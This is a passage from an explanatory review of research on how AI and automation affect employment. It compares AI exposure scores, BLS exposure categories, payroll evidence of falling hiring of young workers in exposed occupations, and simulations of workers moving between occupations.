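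Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of exposed workers whatever their age, education or relative pay. More than half of the average loss came from a higher chance of moving to another employer and earning much less. Labour-augmenting technology raised total wages in the affected jobs, mainly because employers hired more people, and newcomers earned more. But people already in those jobs earned less, especially if they were older, white-collar or well paid. Kogan and colleagues think these workers had skills tied to the older technology.

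An occupation can therefore grow, with steady average pay, while many of its experienced members lose income. A backtest based on employment would count that occupation as unharmed. The German and American results differ for well-paid workers, since German graduates who stayed with their employer gained, but the two groups are defined differently. The American workers who lost income earned more than others in the same job, which often reflects long experience, while the German workers who gained were grouped by having a degree. Other workers in the same American industries also gained, as the productivity effect would predict.

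### What patents leave out

Employers may never use a patented invention. Gathmann and colleagues reduce this problem by checking their measure against job advertisements and websites, but only for whole industries. Their measure also gives a receptionist and an engineer at an electronics company the same exposure, so it cannot show which of them works with AI.

Patents also cover some kinds of AI much better than others. In Europe, inventors can usually patent software only as part of the solution to a technical problem, such as recognising images. In Gathmann and colleagues' data, the industries with the most AI patents make computers, consumer electronics and communications equipment. Hampole and colleagues, using American data on companies' actual use of AI, found that information and professional services used it most, followed by finance. They point out that many business applications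 combine a standard algorithm with the company's own data, which leaves little to patent. If German offices used such systems, the patent measure treats some exposed workers as unexposed, which would make the measured effects of AI too small.

Matching the text of patents to tasks doesn't show whether a technology replaces workers or helps them. Kogan and colleagues therefore assumed that it replaces people in routine tasks and assists them in others. That assumption is doubtful for AI, because Gathmann and colleagues found that AI reduced a task most researchers consider non-routine.

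### AI in use inside companies

Hampole and colleagues used online résumés instead of patents to measure AI use. They searched the LinkedIn profiles of people at listed American companies for employees who described building AI systems, and used a language model to extract what each system was for. They found more than a million uses of AI, mostly from before generative AI. Many of those at JPMorgan Chase concerned fraud detection and financial forecasting, while Walmart's included pricing and supply chains. They counted a use as relevant to an O\*NET task if the similarity between their wording was in the top 5 percent of all pairs. Two accountants at different companies can therefore have different exposure, which a single score for accountants would hide.

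The skills that companies asked for in later job advertisements provide a check on whether AI replaced work in these tasks. Within the same occupation at the same company, a one-standard-deviation rise in a task's exposure to AI reduced demand for the related skills by about 2 percent over five years.

To test their model's prediction that exposure does an occupation less harm when it is concentrated in a few tasks, they calculated the average exposure $\mu$ and its concentration $c$:

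$$\mu = \sum_j \omega_j\,\xi_j, \qquad c = \sum_j \omega_j\,(\xi_j - \mu)^2,$$

where $\xi_j$ is the fraction of a company's AI uses that are relevant to task $j$ and $\omega_j$ is the importance of the task in the occupation. Suppose an occupation has four equally important tasks. If a fifth of the company's AI uses are relevant to each task, $\mu$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0. If four fifths are relevant to one task and none to the others, $\mu$ is still 0.2 but $c$ is 0.12, and the worker has three untouched tasks to move to. Hampole and colleagues multiply both measures by a term that rises with the number of AI uses in the company.

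Fast-growing or struggling companies may adopt AI for reasons that also affect hiring, so the researchers used differences in where companies had traditionally recruited to isolate its effect. A bank whose usual universities began to produce more AI graduates could adopt AI more easily, whatever its own prospects. The researchers estimated that a one-standard-deviation rise in average exposure reduced an occupation's share of a company's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while an equal rise in the concentration of exposure increased it by about 7.5 percent. Occupations with high average exposure also tend to have concentrated exposure, so the two effects partly cancel.

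Companies that used more AI also grew faster in sales, profits and staff. Hampole and colleagues combined all three effects for each occupation group in the first version of their paper, from February 2025. The figures are percentage changes in employment over five years relative to the average job, so a positive number in the first column means the group's tasks were less exposed than average.

| Occupation group | Average exposure | Concentration | Employer's use of AI | Total |
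|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business and financial | −10.1 | +6.2 | +2.0 | −1.9 |
| Architecture and engineering | −6.0 | +2.8 | +0.5 | −2.6 |
| Legal | +10.0 | −6.2 | +2.6 | +6.4 |
| Food preparation and serving | +12.7 | −7.0 | −7.7 | −2.0 |

Employment of cooks and waiters fell relative to other occupations, even though AI could do almost none of their tasks, because their employers used little AI and grew more slowly. A score based on waiters' tasks could not have predicted this. The gain for lawyers is probably specific to the period studied, since generative AI handles legal text far better than the systems in these data.

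Hampole and colleagues compare jobs and companies within the same year, so their estimates of the offsetting effects are all relative. They exclude anything AI did to every job at once and cannot show whether it raised or lowered total employment. The sample also misses AI that companies bought from outside suppliers, and it underrepresents workers such as cooks, who are less likely than professionals to have a LinkedIn profile.

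In Hampole and colleagues' data, AI exposure accounts for about 14 percent of the differences in employment growth between occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores accounted for 2.4 percent in Coelli and Borland's test. Hampole and colleagues had an advantage because they measured technology while companies were using it and estimated the weights from the same employment changes they were explaining. Even so, most of the variation has other causes.

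These results provide little evidence about generative AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread job losses in payroll data up to June 2026. However, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of less exposed workers of the same age.

### Scoring a job that keeps changing

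A forecast for the next decade or two that uses one year's task list assumes that the list will still describe the job at the end of that period. But task lists can become outdated quickly. Between 2006 and 2018, the share of German workers who said they organised or planned other people's work rose from 67 to 76 percent.

Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks in 2010 and machines could do seven of them, so it scores 70 percent on a measure like Dengler and Matthes's. Over the next ten years, employers automate five of the seven and add three tasks that only people can do. The job now has eight tasks, of which machines could do two, so its score is 25 percent. Someone comparing the two scores might conclude that the forecast was far too high, although most of the automation it described took place. Employment figures alone may show no change.

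Even an updated task list does not show whether exposure to a technology will raise or lower employment. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, matched American patents to tasks over almost two centuries, using a language model to write a new task list for each occupation in every decade from 1850 to 2010. Exposure of manual tasks was consistently associated with falling employment. Exposure of cognitive tasks was associated with rising employment until the 1960s, then with falling employment as computers began to do the work. A forecaster in 1950 who relied on the earlier pattern would have got the direction wrong for office work. The early task lists may contain some hindsight, because the model was also trained on later accounts of those jobs.

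Researchers have begun to measure task changes more often. Ahn and Carollo (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that American workers with high AI exposure and adoption have increasingly switched activities within the same job since language models arrived. They also find larger declines in how often these workers change jobs. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) have asked Americans since August 2025 about their use of AI in the ten most important tasks of their occupation.

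Such surveys can still miss new tasks. The ten tasks come from official descriptions of the occupation, and the German survey listed the same 17 tasks in every wave. If AI creates a task that is on neither list, such as correcting a chatbot's answers to customers, workers can report it only under an old heading, if at all. This makes the reinstatement effect harder to observe than the displacement effect, even when researchers ask workers directly.

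## AI exposure scores and their first comparison with employment

Frey and Osborne judged each occupation as a whole. Most later forecasters have rated the tasks or abilities within an occupation one at a time and averaged the ratings into an exposure score, which measures how much of the work AI could do or speed up. Readers often misread a score of 0.6 as a 60 percent chance that the job will disappear.

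### Can AI halve the time a task takes?

The most widely used score, from *GPTs are GPTs* by Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, uses ratings from 2023. They counted an O\*NET task as exposed if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality. Both the language model GPT-4 and people who knew the technology rated the tasks, placing each in one of four classes.

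| Class | Meaning | Credit in the main score |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | AI cannot halve the time | 0 |
| E1 | A language model alone can halve it | 1 |
| E2 | A language model can halve it only with extra software built around it | 0.5 |
| E3 | A language model can halve it only if it can also interpret images | 0.5 |

The occupation's score is a weighted average of these credits. In the version that Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, use, it is

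$$E_o = \sum_i \pi_{oi}\,\beta_{oi},$$

where $\beta_{oi}$ is the credit for task $i$ and $\pi_{oi}$ is the estimated share of working time that people in occupation $o$ spend on it.

Suppose a bank employee spends 40 percent of the day counting cash, 36 percent answering questions about accounts and 24 percent writing letters to customers. AI doesn't help with counting cash (E0) and halves the time the letters take (E1). It can help with the questions only if the bank connects it to customers' records (E2). With half credit for E2 tasks, the score is 0.24 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.42. It would be 0.24 if E2 tasks got no credit and 0.60 if they got full credit.

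Even the highest score does not determine what happens to employment, which also depends on how much more customers buy. The scoring rule also does not distinguish a tool that helps workers from one that replaces them. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4 separately rate how fully a language model could automate each task. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.94 between those ratings and the main score. Either the tasks AI speeds up are nearly always the tasks it can take over, or GPT-4 could not tell the two apart.

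Ratings by a language model can also be unstable. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) asked models to classify tasks without any evidence, then changed only the setting that controls how random the models' answers are. More than 20 percent of the labels changed. When the models were given news reports, research abstracts and descriptions of working conditions, fewer than 1.6 percent did. Stable labels can still be wrong, and news about AI is often promotional.

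### Abilities and observed use

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2021) based their exposure score on abilities instead of tasks. They chose ten applications in which AI was improving quickly, such as reading comprehension, translation, image recognition and strategy games. For each application, 200 people recruited online judged whether it could be used for each of 52 abilities in O\*NET. An occupation's score is the average over its abilities, weighted towards those that matter most in the job. Lawyers and teachers score high because much of their work depends on language. The score does not measure time saved, so it is less closely tied to labour demand than Eloundou and colleagues' score.

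The AI company Anthropic instead measures what people already use its assistant, Claude, to do. Its researchers Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) matched anonymised work conversations, and requests that companies' software sends to Claude, to O\*NET tasks. Their exposure score for task $i$ is

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\{n_i \ge 100\} \times \mathbf{1}\{\beta_i \ge 0.5\} \times \left(0.5 + 0.5\,a_i\right),$$

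where $n_i$ is the number of times the task appears in the sample, $\beta_i$ is its credit from Eloundou and colleagues, and $a_i$ is the share of uses in which people hand the task over instead of working on it with Claude. Each bold 1 equals one if the condition in brackets holds and zero if it does not. A task that appears 300 times and that users hand over in 60 percent of cases scores 0.8. If it appears only 90 times, it scores zero.

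Occupation scores, which average the task scores weighted by the estimated time each task takes, range from 0 to 0.73 with a mean of 0.08. A zero is hard to interpret because AI may be unable to do the task, workers may not have tried using it, or they may use another company's product, as many lawyers do. A task that the 2023 raters considered out of reach for AI also scores zero because of the condition on $\beta_i$, however often people now give it to Claude.

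### Which occupations rank high

Steele and Cruz compared seven scores, including Frey and Osborne's and their own, which combines data on the use of Claude and ChatGPT. The others include Webb's (2020) score, which matches the wording of AI patents to task descriptions, and a 2018 measure for which online workers rated activities against 23 criteria for suitability for machine learning. The table omits Massenkoff and McCrory's score because its correlation with Steele and Cruz's is 0.89.

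| Score | Two most exposed occupations | Relation to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Telemarketers, insurance underwriters | Strongly negative |
| Suitability for machine learning, 2018 | Mechanical drafters, morticians | None |
| Webb, AI patents | Wastewater treatment operators, civil engineering technicians | Positive |
| Felten and colleagues, abilities | Genetic counsellors, financial examiners | Strongly positive |
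| Eloundou and colleagues, tasks | Telephone operators, telemarketers | Positive |
| Steele and Cruz, observed use | Data warehousing specialists, business intelligence analysts | Positive |

Well-paid workers were the least at risk in Frey and Osborne's scores, but they are the most exposed in most newer ones. Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations is essentially uncorrelated with Eloundou and colleagues', although telemarketers are near the top of both. Frey and Osborne's scores depend on originality and persuasion being hard to automate, and language models have since made both easier to automate.

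The newer scores also differ from each other, though the two based on use agree because both rely on Claude data. Eloundou and colleagues' score agrees fairly well with Felten and colleagues' because both rate what AI could do with language. Webb's patent-based score and the 2018 measure have little in common with the others. The 2018 scores run only from 2.83 to 3.91 on a five-point scale, so tiny differences decide the order, which may explain some odd rankings, such as morticians near the top.

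Steele and Cruz average five of the scores to help people choose a career, leaving out Frey and Osborne's as the oldest and most anomalous. Averaging reduces random error if all the scores measure the same thing. But these scores measure different things, including patents, language abilities and chatbot use, so a middling average can come from scores that are all moderate or from a mix of high and low ones.

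### How the weights change who is exposed

Mouchel and colleagues tested how much the headline numbers depend on researchers' choices. They gave seven openly available language models news reports and research abstracts about each task, and had them rate all 18,796 occupation-task pairs in O\*NET under an updated version of the 2023 rule. Eloundou and colleagues had given half credit to tasks that need extra software or image recognition. Mouchel and colleagues varied that credit and counted the American workers in occupations scoring above 0.5.

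| Credit for tasks needing software or images | Eloundou and colleagues' labels (millions of workers) | New ratings (millions) | New ratings, weighted to match Claude use (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the same 2023 labels, the exposed share of the workforce can therefore be about 4 percent or about 57 percent, depending on the credit. This choice matters even more than the cut-off for high risk did in Frey and Osborne's forecast. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right value, because the credit expresses how much unbuilt software should count as exposure today. Full credit may be reasonable for a ten-year forecast, since companies have time to build the software, but a value near zero makes more sense for explaining employment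 in 2024.

The weights given to tasks within an occupation matter much less. Eloundou and colleagues, and later Massenkoff and McCrory, found that their results barely changed when they used different weights.

Using evidence about current systems also changes some occupations' scores substantially. In the version matched to Claude use, court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05, while paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 and market research analysts from 0.50 to 0.89. Matching to use introduces its own distortion because more than 90 percent of tasks show no recorded Claude use, which led the procedure to give about half the weight to the model that rated tasks lowest.

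Mouchel and colleagues tested how well exposure scores predict which tasks people bring to Claude, using only tasks that Eloundou and colleagues had rated as exposed. The widely used 2023 labels were only slightly better than guessing. They scored 0.54 on an accuracy measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the new ratings scored between 0.64 and 0.67. For whole occupations, the old and new ratings rank exposure almost equally well, and every version has a rank correlation with Claude use of about 0.7.

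### The Bureau of Labor Statistics classification

On 27 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published an AI exposure rating for each of 831 occupations alongside its employment projections for 2025 to 2035. According to BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, the rating combines five sources. Three are theoretical scores by Felten and colleagues, Eloundou and colleagues, and Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two use observed conversations with Claude and with Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

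The statisticians converted each of the five sources into percentile ranks from 0 to 1 and used predictions to fill in the 211 missing values out of 4,155. They then took the median rank of the three theoretical sources and of the two observed ones. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and observed ranks of 0.7 and 0.5 would get the pair (0.8, 0.6). A clustering algorithm grouped occupations with similar pairs into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. The very high category has 206 occupations, including customer service representatives and web developers, as the trade publication TechInformed reported.

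The ranks show only which jobs are more exposed than others, so a "very high" rating does not mean that AI can do most of the work. The sources also overlap, since three of the five depend on Eloundou and colleagues' rule. Eisfeldt and others applied that rule with an older language model, and Anthropic's measure uses Eloundou and colleagues' ratings as a filter. The theoretical sources describe AI as it was in mid-2023 or earlier, before AI systems could carry out long pieces of work on their own.

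BLS says the categories do not forecast employment, wages, productivity or adoption, or estimate how many workers AI will replace. It also notes that all five sources treat tasks as independent, which leaves out the bottlenecks and complementarities that determine the outcome in task-based models.

Occupations with similar AI exposure can have very different employment projections. Customer service representatives and web developers are both in the top exposure category, but BLS expects the number of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent by 2035 and the number of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), BLS projects growth of 3.5 percent for total employment and 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations. A year earlier, it had projected 10.1 percent for computer and mathematical occupations over 2024 to 2034.

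The BLS employment projections are not an independent check on the scores, because BLS staff used Felten and colleagues' scores, and later Eloundou and colleagues', to choose which occupations to research for possible effects of AI, according to BLS slides. They then adjusted the projections cautiously. BLS says in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* that it assumes technology will advance at its historical pace, and that it departs from past trends only where the evidence is convincing.

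For customer service, that caution may have made the projected decline too small. The projected 5 percent fall amounts to 141,800 jobs over ten years. The Daily Herald, a regional newspaper, reported that BLS's own survey of employers showed a loss of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. The two figures come from different counts, and the fall may not continue, but another loss of that size would equal most of the projected ten-year decline.

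### Tests on data from before ChatGPT

The OECD tested an AI exposure score much as it had tested automation risk. Georgieff and Hyee (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Employment*, adapted Felten and colleagues' approach to 23 countries and compared the scores with employment growth from 2012 to 2019. They found no clear relationship overall. Among occupations where people use computers a lot, employment grew faster in the more exposed ones. Where computer use was low, there were signs that hours worked grew more slowly in the more exposed occupations. Many of the exposed occupations with high computer use are professional ones, which had been growing anyway, so the positive result may reflect rising education as much as AI.

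*AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, by Frank and colleagues, compares several exposure scores with job losses instead of total employment, using monthly records from US state unemployment insurance offices for 2010 to 2020. Single scores predicted unemployment poorly, but a combination of scores explained an additional 18 percent of the variation after accounting for education, skills, season and region. That is a stronger result than any backtest of Frey and Osborne's scores, though a combination of many scores can fit past data more easily than one score can. The period also ended before generative AI was widely used, so the scores may have picked out occupations that were insecure for other reasons.

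Steele and Cruz summarise a 2022 study in which Daron Acemoglu and others followed American job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. Employers whose work was more exposed to AI advertised more jobs requiring AI skills and fewer other jobs. Felten and colleagues' score predicted the AI advertisements better than Webb's or the 2018 measure did. This is evidence mainly about adoption, since an employer that looks for AI specialists probably intends to use AI.

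### Young workers in American payroll records

The best-known test of employment since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen first circulated in August 2025 and updated a year later. They used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Their main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five equal groups by Eloundou and colleagues' AI exposure score.

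Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, against 6 percent for the whole sample. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three, a relative shortfall of 19 percent (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15 percent in July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among older workers.

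The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in unexposed ones, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised it in exposed jobs. Base pay hardly differed by exposure, either among people who stayed in their jobs or among young recruits. Autor and Thompson's theory is consistent with this if AI took over expert and inexpert tasks about equally. Pay may also adjust slowly, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

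To separate AI that replaces work from AI that assists it, the researchers added Anthropic's data on how people use Claude. They put three measures into one regression: how much people use Claude for an occupation's tasks, how often they hand those tasks over to it, and how often they work on them with it. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over. This association weakened with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. In the over-40 group, each standard deviation increase in working with Claude was associated with about 2 percent higher growth. These results are better evidence of displacement than the overall gap because they connect the losses to the kind of use that task models predict will cause them.

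#### Interest rates, education and remote work

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and this may have led companies that borrow to grow to stop hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations while controlling for other features of the work. The table covers workers aged 22 to 25 at firms present in the data since January 2018.

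| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity of the occupation to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 points |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points (weakly significant) |
| Interest rates, graduates and remote work together | −8.0 points (not significant) |

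Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but barely exposed to AI. The measure of sensitivity comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the rises of 2022 affected office work, as the authors acknowledge. The gap has also kept widening since rates stabilised and began to fall, which is hard to explain by borrowing costs.

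Controlling for education matters much more, halving the gap from 18 points to 9. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few unexposed graduate jobs for comparison. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore present the two estimates as a range. The 18-point estimate is better if a high share of graduates mostly indicates work that AI can do, while the 9-point estimate is closer if graduates had separate problems, such as schooling lost in the pandemic. Even in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed jobs, so education cannot explain all of the decline.

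Remote work is a rival explanation for the fall in entry-level employment because working from home makes beginners more expensive to train. Steele and Cruz describe a study by Lambert and Schindler (2026) of job advertisements and new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Lambert and Schindler conclude that remote work explains the fall better than AI does. In their data, remote work and AI exposure have a correlation of 0.7, so their effects are difficult to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed the same method as closely as they could with payroll records and found that AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new recruits. They attribute the difference to Lambert and Schindler's use of online career profiles and a different definition of a junior job.

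#### Earlier trends

Young people's employment in exposed occupations was already moving differently from other employment before ChatGPT. It held up better in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, and by mid-2020 the exposed jobs had gained about 13 points relative to 2018 and 2019. That lead had disappeared by November 2022, and the exposed jobs have since fallen about 17 points below their 2018 and 2019 position.

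The fall since mid-2020 therefore totals about 30 points, and nearly half of it reverses a temporary boom. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only the part below the starting level as unexplained by the pandemic. A simple return to normal should have stopped in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't show what caused the fall below the starting level. They call their own results descriptive and mention a later study by Frank and others that found conditions in exposed jobs worsening before ChatGPT.

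#### Routine work

The main tables do not control for routine tasks, the variable that removed most of the predictive power of Frey and Osborne's scores. This matters because the highly exposed jobs include bank tellers, file clerks, bookkeeping clerks and receptionists, and computers had been reducing employment in these jobs for decades. An occupation in slow decline often loses its youngest workers first, since leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone.

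Two results count against this explanation. A steady decline in routine office work should have left exposed occupations worse placed in 2022 than in 2018, but they were in about the same position, although the end of the pandemic boom may have hidden some of the decline. The link to handing tasks over to Claude also holds when overall use is in the same regression. A third result, that the gap hardly changes when the researchers leave out computer occupations or technology firms, counts only against an explanation based on software hiring, because the gap would also persist if clerical work drove it. These results don't replace the missing control. Adding the four categories of the 2003 table would be a simple test.

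#### Does the gap exist outside the sample?

The most serious doubt is about the size of the effect nationwide. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than the average employer, with more manufacturing and less retail and catering, and their staff work in more exposed occupations. About 30 percent of records lacked a job title, which the researchers filled in from the same person's other records where they could.

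Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the comparison with the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 points in the survey, which is within the margin of error of zero, and 13.2 points in the payroll sample. Household surveys record occupations less precisely, which would make the gap look smaller, and the payroll gap has widened since 2024. Even so, the 19 percent is best read as a finding about the employers in the sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a study of government records by Tucker (2026), which finds similar patterns by age and industry before any adjustment.

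### Evidence from other data and other countries

Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in the hiring of young people into exposed jobs in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. In June 2026 the European Central Bank published a study of American employment that compares occupations by the risk that AI will substitute for workers. *AI and the US labour market*, TheNote.app's summary of the study, reports that AI widened the gap in employment growth between high-risk and low-risk occupations from 2019 to 2025, but that pay did not diverge. The starting year makes this result hard to interpret, because the period includes the whole pandemic and three years in which few employers used generative AI.

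Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of actual AI chatbot use among about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven exposed occupations to government records of employment and pay. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours within two years of ChatGPT's release. This result is consistent with the American finding that experienced workers kept their jobs. It is much weaker evidence about beginners who were not hired, because the study mostly compares people who already had jobs.

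The French Treasury (DG Trésor) concludes in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because adoption is recent and still modest. It does see a slowdown in the employment of young workers, and it also warns that some companies cite AI to justify redundancies they would have made anyway. French firms expect a moderate fall in employment over the next three years. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, surveyed about 7,000 firms in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mainly in support functions such as administration.

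In one international study, pay followed a different pattern from employment. Steele and Cruz report that Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026) examined job advertisements in 39 countries. In the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, advertised wages rose slightly more in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks. Autor and Thompson's model predicts this because people hired for these jobs now need the expert skills that the remaining tasks require.

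A study of company spending found the opposite of the American payroll results. The business payments company Ramp and the workforce data company Revelio Labs followed nearly 22,000 firms. Among those that started paying for AI, the third that spent most had 10.2 percent more employees two years later, with most of the increase in entry-level jobs. The other firms showed no significant change. Steele and Cruz doubt that AI caused the growth, because the heavy spenders paid only about 33 dollars a month per employee. A growing firm is more likely both to buy new software and to hire beginners.

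## Simulations: where workers would move if their tasks were automated

Studies of employment since ChatGPT's release cover only about four years, and most count the people employers hire but do not follow those who have to go elsewhere. In simulations, researchers assume that machines take over certain jobs or tasks, then use what they know about workers' ability to change occupation to calculate the resulting unemployment or pay.

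*Occupational mobility and automation* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2021) simulates workers moving between occupations, based on observed changes of occupation. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates how good individual workers are at each kind of task. Althoff and Reichardt (June 2026) model AI as able to make a task easier, as well as to speed it up or take it over.

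| | Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Freund and Mann | Althoff and Reichardt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | Moves between 464 occupations, and an automation score for each | Pay and job histories, time spent on 38 kinds of task, and one automated task | Pay, job histories and test scores, and ratings of what AI can do in 19,530 tasks |
| What the model solves | Firings, vacancies and hires, period by period | Each worker's choice of occupation before and after automation | Prices at which the supply of each occupation's work equals demand |
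| What comes out | Unemployment by occupation | Changes in individual workers' pay | Pay, inequality and the size of occupations |
| What it leaves out | Pay and geography | Unemployment, price changes and the cost of switching | Unemployment and new tasks |

All three models hold the total number of jobs constant by assumption, so they cannot test whether 47 percent of jobs, or any other share, would disappear.

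### A map of moves between occupations

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues built their network from American survey data for 2010 to 2017. It gives the probability $A_{ij}$ that someone who leaves a job in occupation $i$ next takes one in occupation $j$, which can be the same occupation. *Network-driven differences in mobility and optimal transitions among automatable jobs* (Dworkin, 2019) built a similar network from the skills that jobs share. Observed moves also reflect licences and other barriers to entry, which task distance does not capture.

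In each period of the simulation, employers fire some workers and open some vacancies. Every unemployed worker then applies for one job, and the probability that a worker from occupation $i$ applies in occupation $j$ is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{v_j A_{ij}}{\sum_l v_l A_{il}},$$

where $v_j$ is the number of vacancies in $j$. Employers hire one applicant at random for each vacancy, and everyone else tries again in the next period.

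Suppose half of the people who leave a job in occupation A usually take another job in A, 40 percent go to B and 10 percent go to C. If A has 10 vacancies, B has 20 and C has 100, multiplying each share by the number of vacancies gives 5, 8 and 10, so 22 percent apply in A, 35 percent in B and 43 percent in C. If automation removes A's vacancies, 44 percent apply in B and 56 percent in C. The formula may count large occupations twice, because the observed moves already reflect how many jobs each occupation offered at the time.

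For the main scenario, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used Frey and Osborne's scores. They took a score of 0.72 to mean that machines take over 72% of an occupation's jobs, though they acknowledge that the scores do not mean this. They also assumed that shorter working hours create enough jobs elsewhere to replace those lost, and that the change takes 30 years, with most of it happening over about ten of those years.

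Unemployment can rise in this model even if the number of jobs does not fall. Suppose two occupations have 200 applicants and 200 vacancies between them. If each occupation has 100 of each, random applications fill about 126 vacancies in a period, because some vacancies attract several people and others none. If 150 people apply in an occupation with 50 vacancies and 50 apply in one with 150, random applications fill only about 90.

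In the simulation, American unemployment starts at 5.3 percent and peaks at 6.7 percent. If every worker could move to any occupation equally easily, it would start at 4.1 percent and peak at 4.7 percent. Limited mobility more than doubles the rise, from 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points.

Occupations with the same score can have very different outcomes. Dispatchers and pharmacy aides both score about 0.72, but long-term unemployment (more than 27 weeks) rises by 21 percent among dispatchers and falls by about 17 percent among pharmacy aides, who can move more easily to growing occupations. Long-term unemployment also rises among childcare workers and electricians, whose scores are below 0.2, because displaced workers from other occupations compete for their jobs, a ripple effect of the kind Acemoglu and colleagues describe.

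#### What drives the result

The rise in total unemployment depends on how unevenly automation is spread across occupations. When the researchers replaced Frey and Osborne's scores with the 2018 measure of suitability for machine learning, which is nearly the same for most occupations, total unemployment did not noticeably change. Equally exposed occupations still differed in unemployment, so this result is more robust than the rise in total unemployment.

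The exact figures are less stable. *Automation and occupational mobility* (del Rio-Chanona, Mealy and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, put the rise among dispatchers at 19 percent. It put the extra unemployment that limited mobility causes before any automation at 25 percent instead of 29.

The map also stays fixed during the simulation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn in their 2025 review, *AI and jobs*, that large job losses in central groups of occupations could close existing routes between others. New routes could also open. Automation did less harm when the researchers added links between occupations that share work activities, as retraining might.

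#### How much of it has met data

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared their model with the Beveridge curve, the tendency of unemployment to fall when vacancies rise. They chose the model's parameters to reproduce the American curve from the end of 2007 to 2018, so the good fit is partly a result of that choice. The fit is also for the whole economy, so it does not test the predictions for dispatchers or electricians. Calibrating the model without the curve changed the figures but not the overall pattern.

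Later work has not filled this gap. Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model*, re-estimated three of the parameters. They had no real series of employment and vacancies by occupation, so they used data generated by the model itself. Their method recovered the known values, which shows that the method works but not that the model describes the labour market. *Skill and spatial mismatches for sustainable development in Brazil* (2025) applies the model to occupations in each Brazilian region and again finds that the same change in demand leads to different levels of unemployment, but this is also a simulation.

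A direct test would compare long-term unemployment across occupations that lost jobs at the same rate in the past. If workers with many growing occupations nearby did no better than those with few, the main result would be wrong. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest improving the calibration with data from past recessions, which could also be used for this test.

The automation scenario is already doubtful, because high-risk occupations lost hardly any of their share of American jobs in Coelli and Borland's test. The 6.7 percent peak is therefore best read as a result of assuming that scenario rather than as a forecast.

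### Different workers in the same occupation

The network model treats everyone in an occupation alike. Freund and Mann instead use a version of Gathmann and Schönberg's model in which each worker has a separate skill for each of 38 kinds of task. A worker's log wage is the sum of a constant for the occupation, the average of the worker's skills weighted by the time spent on each kind of task in that occupation, and a random term.

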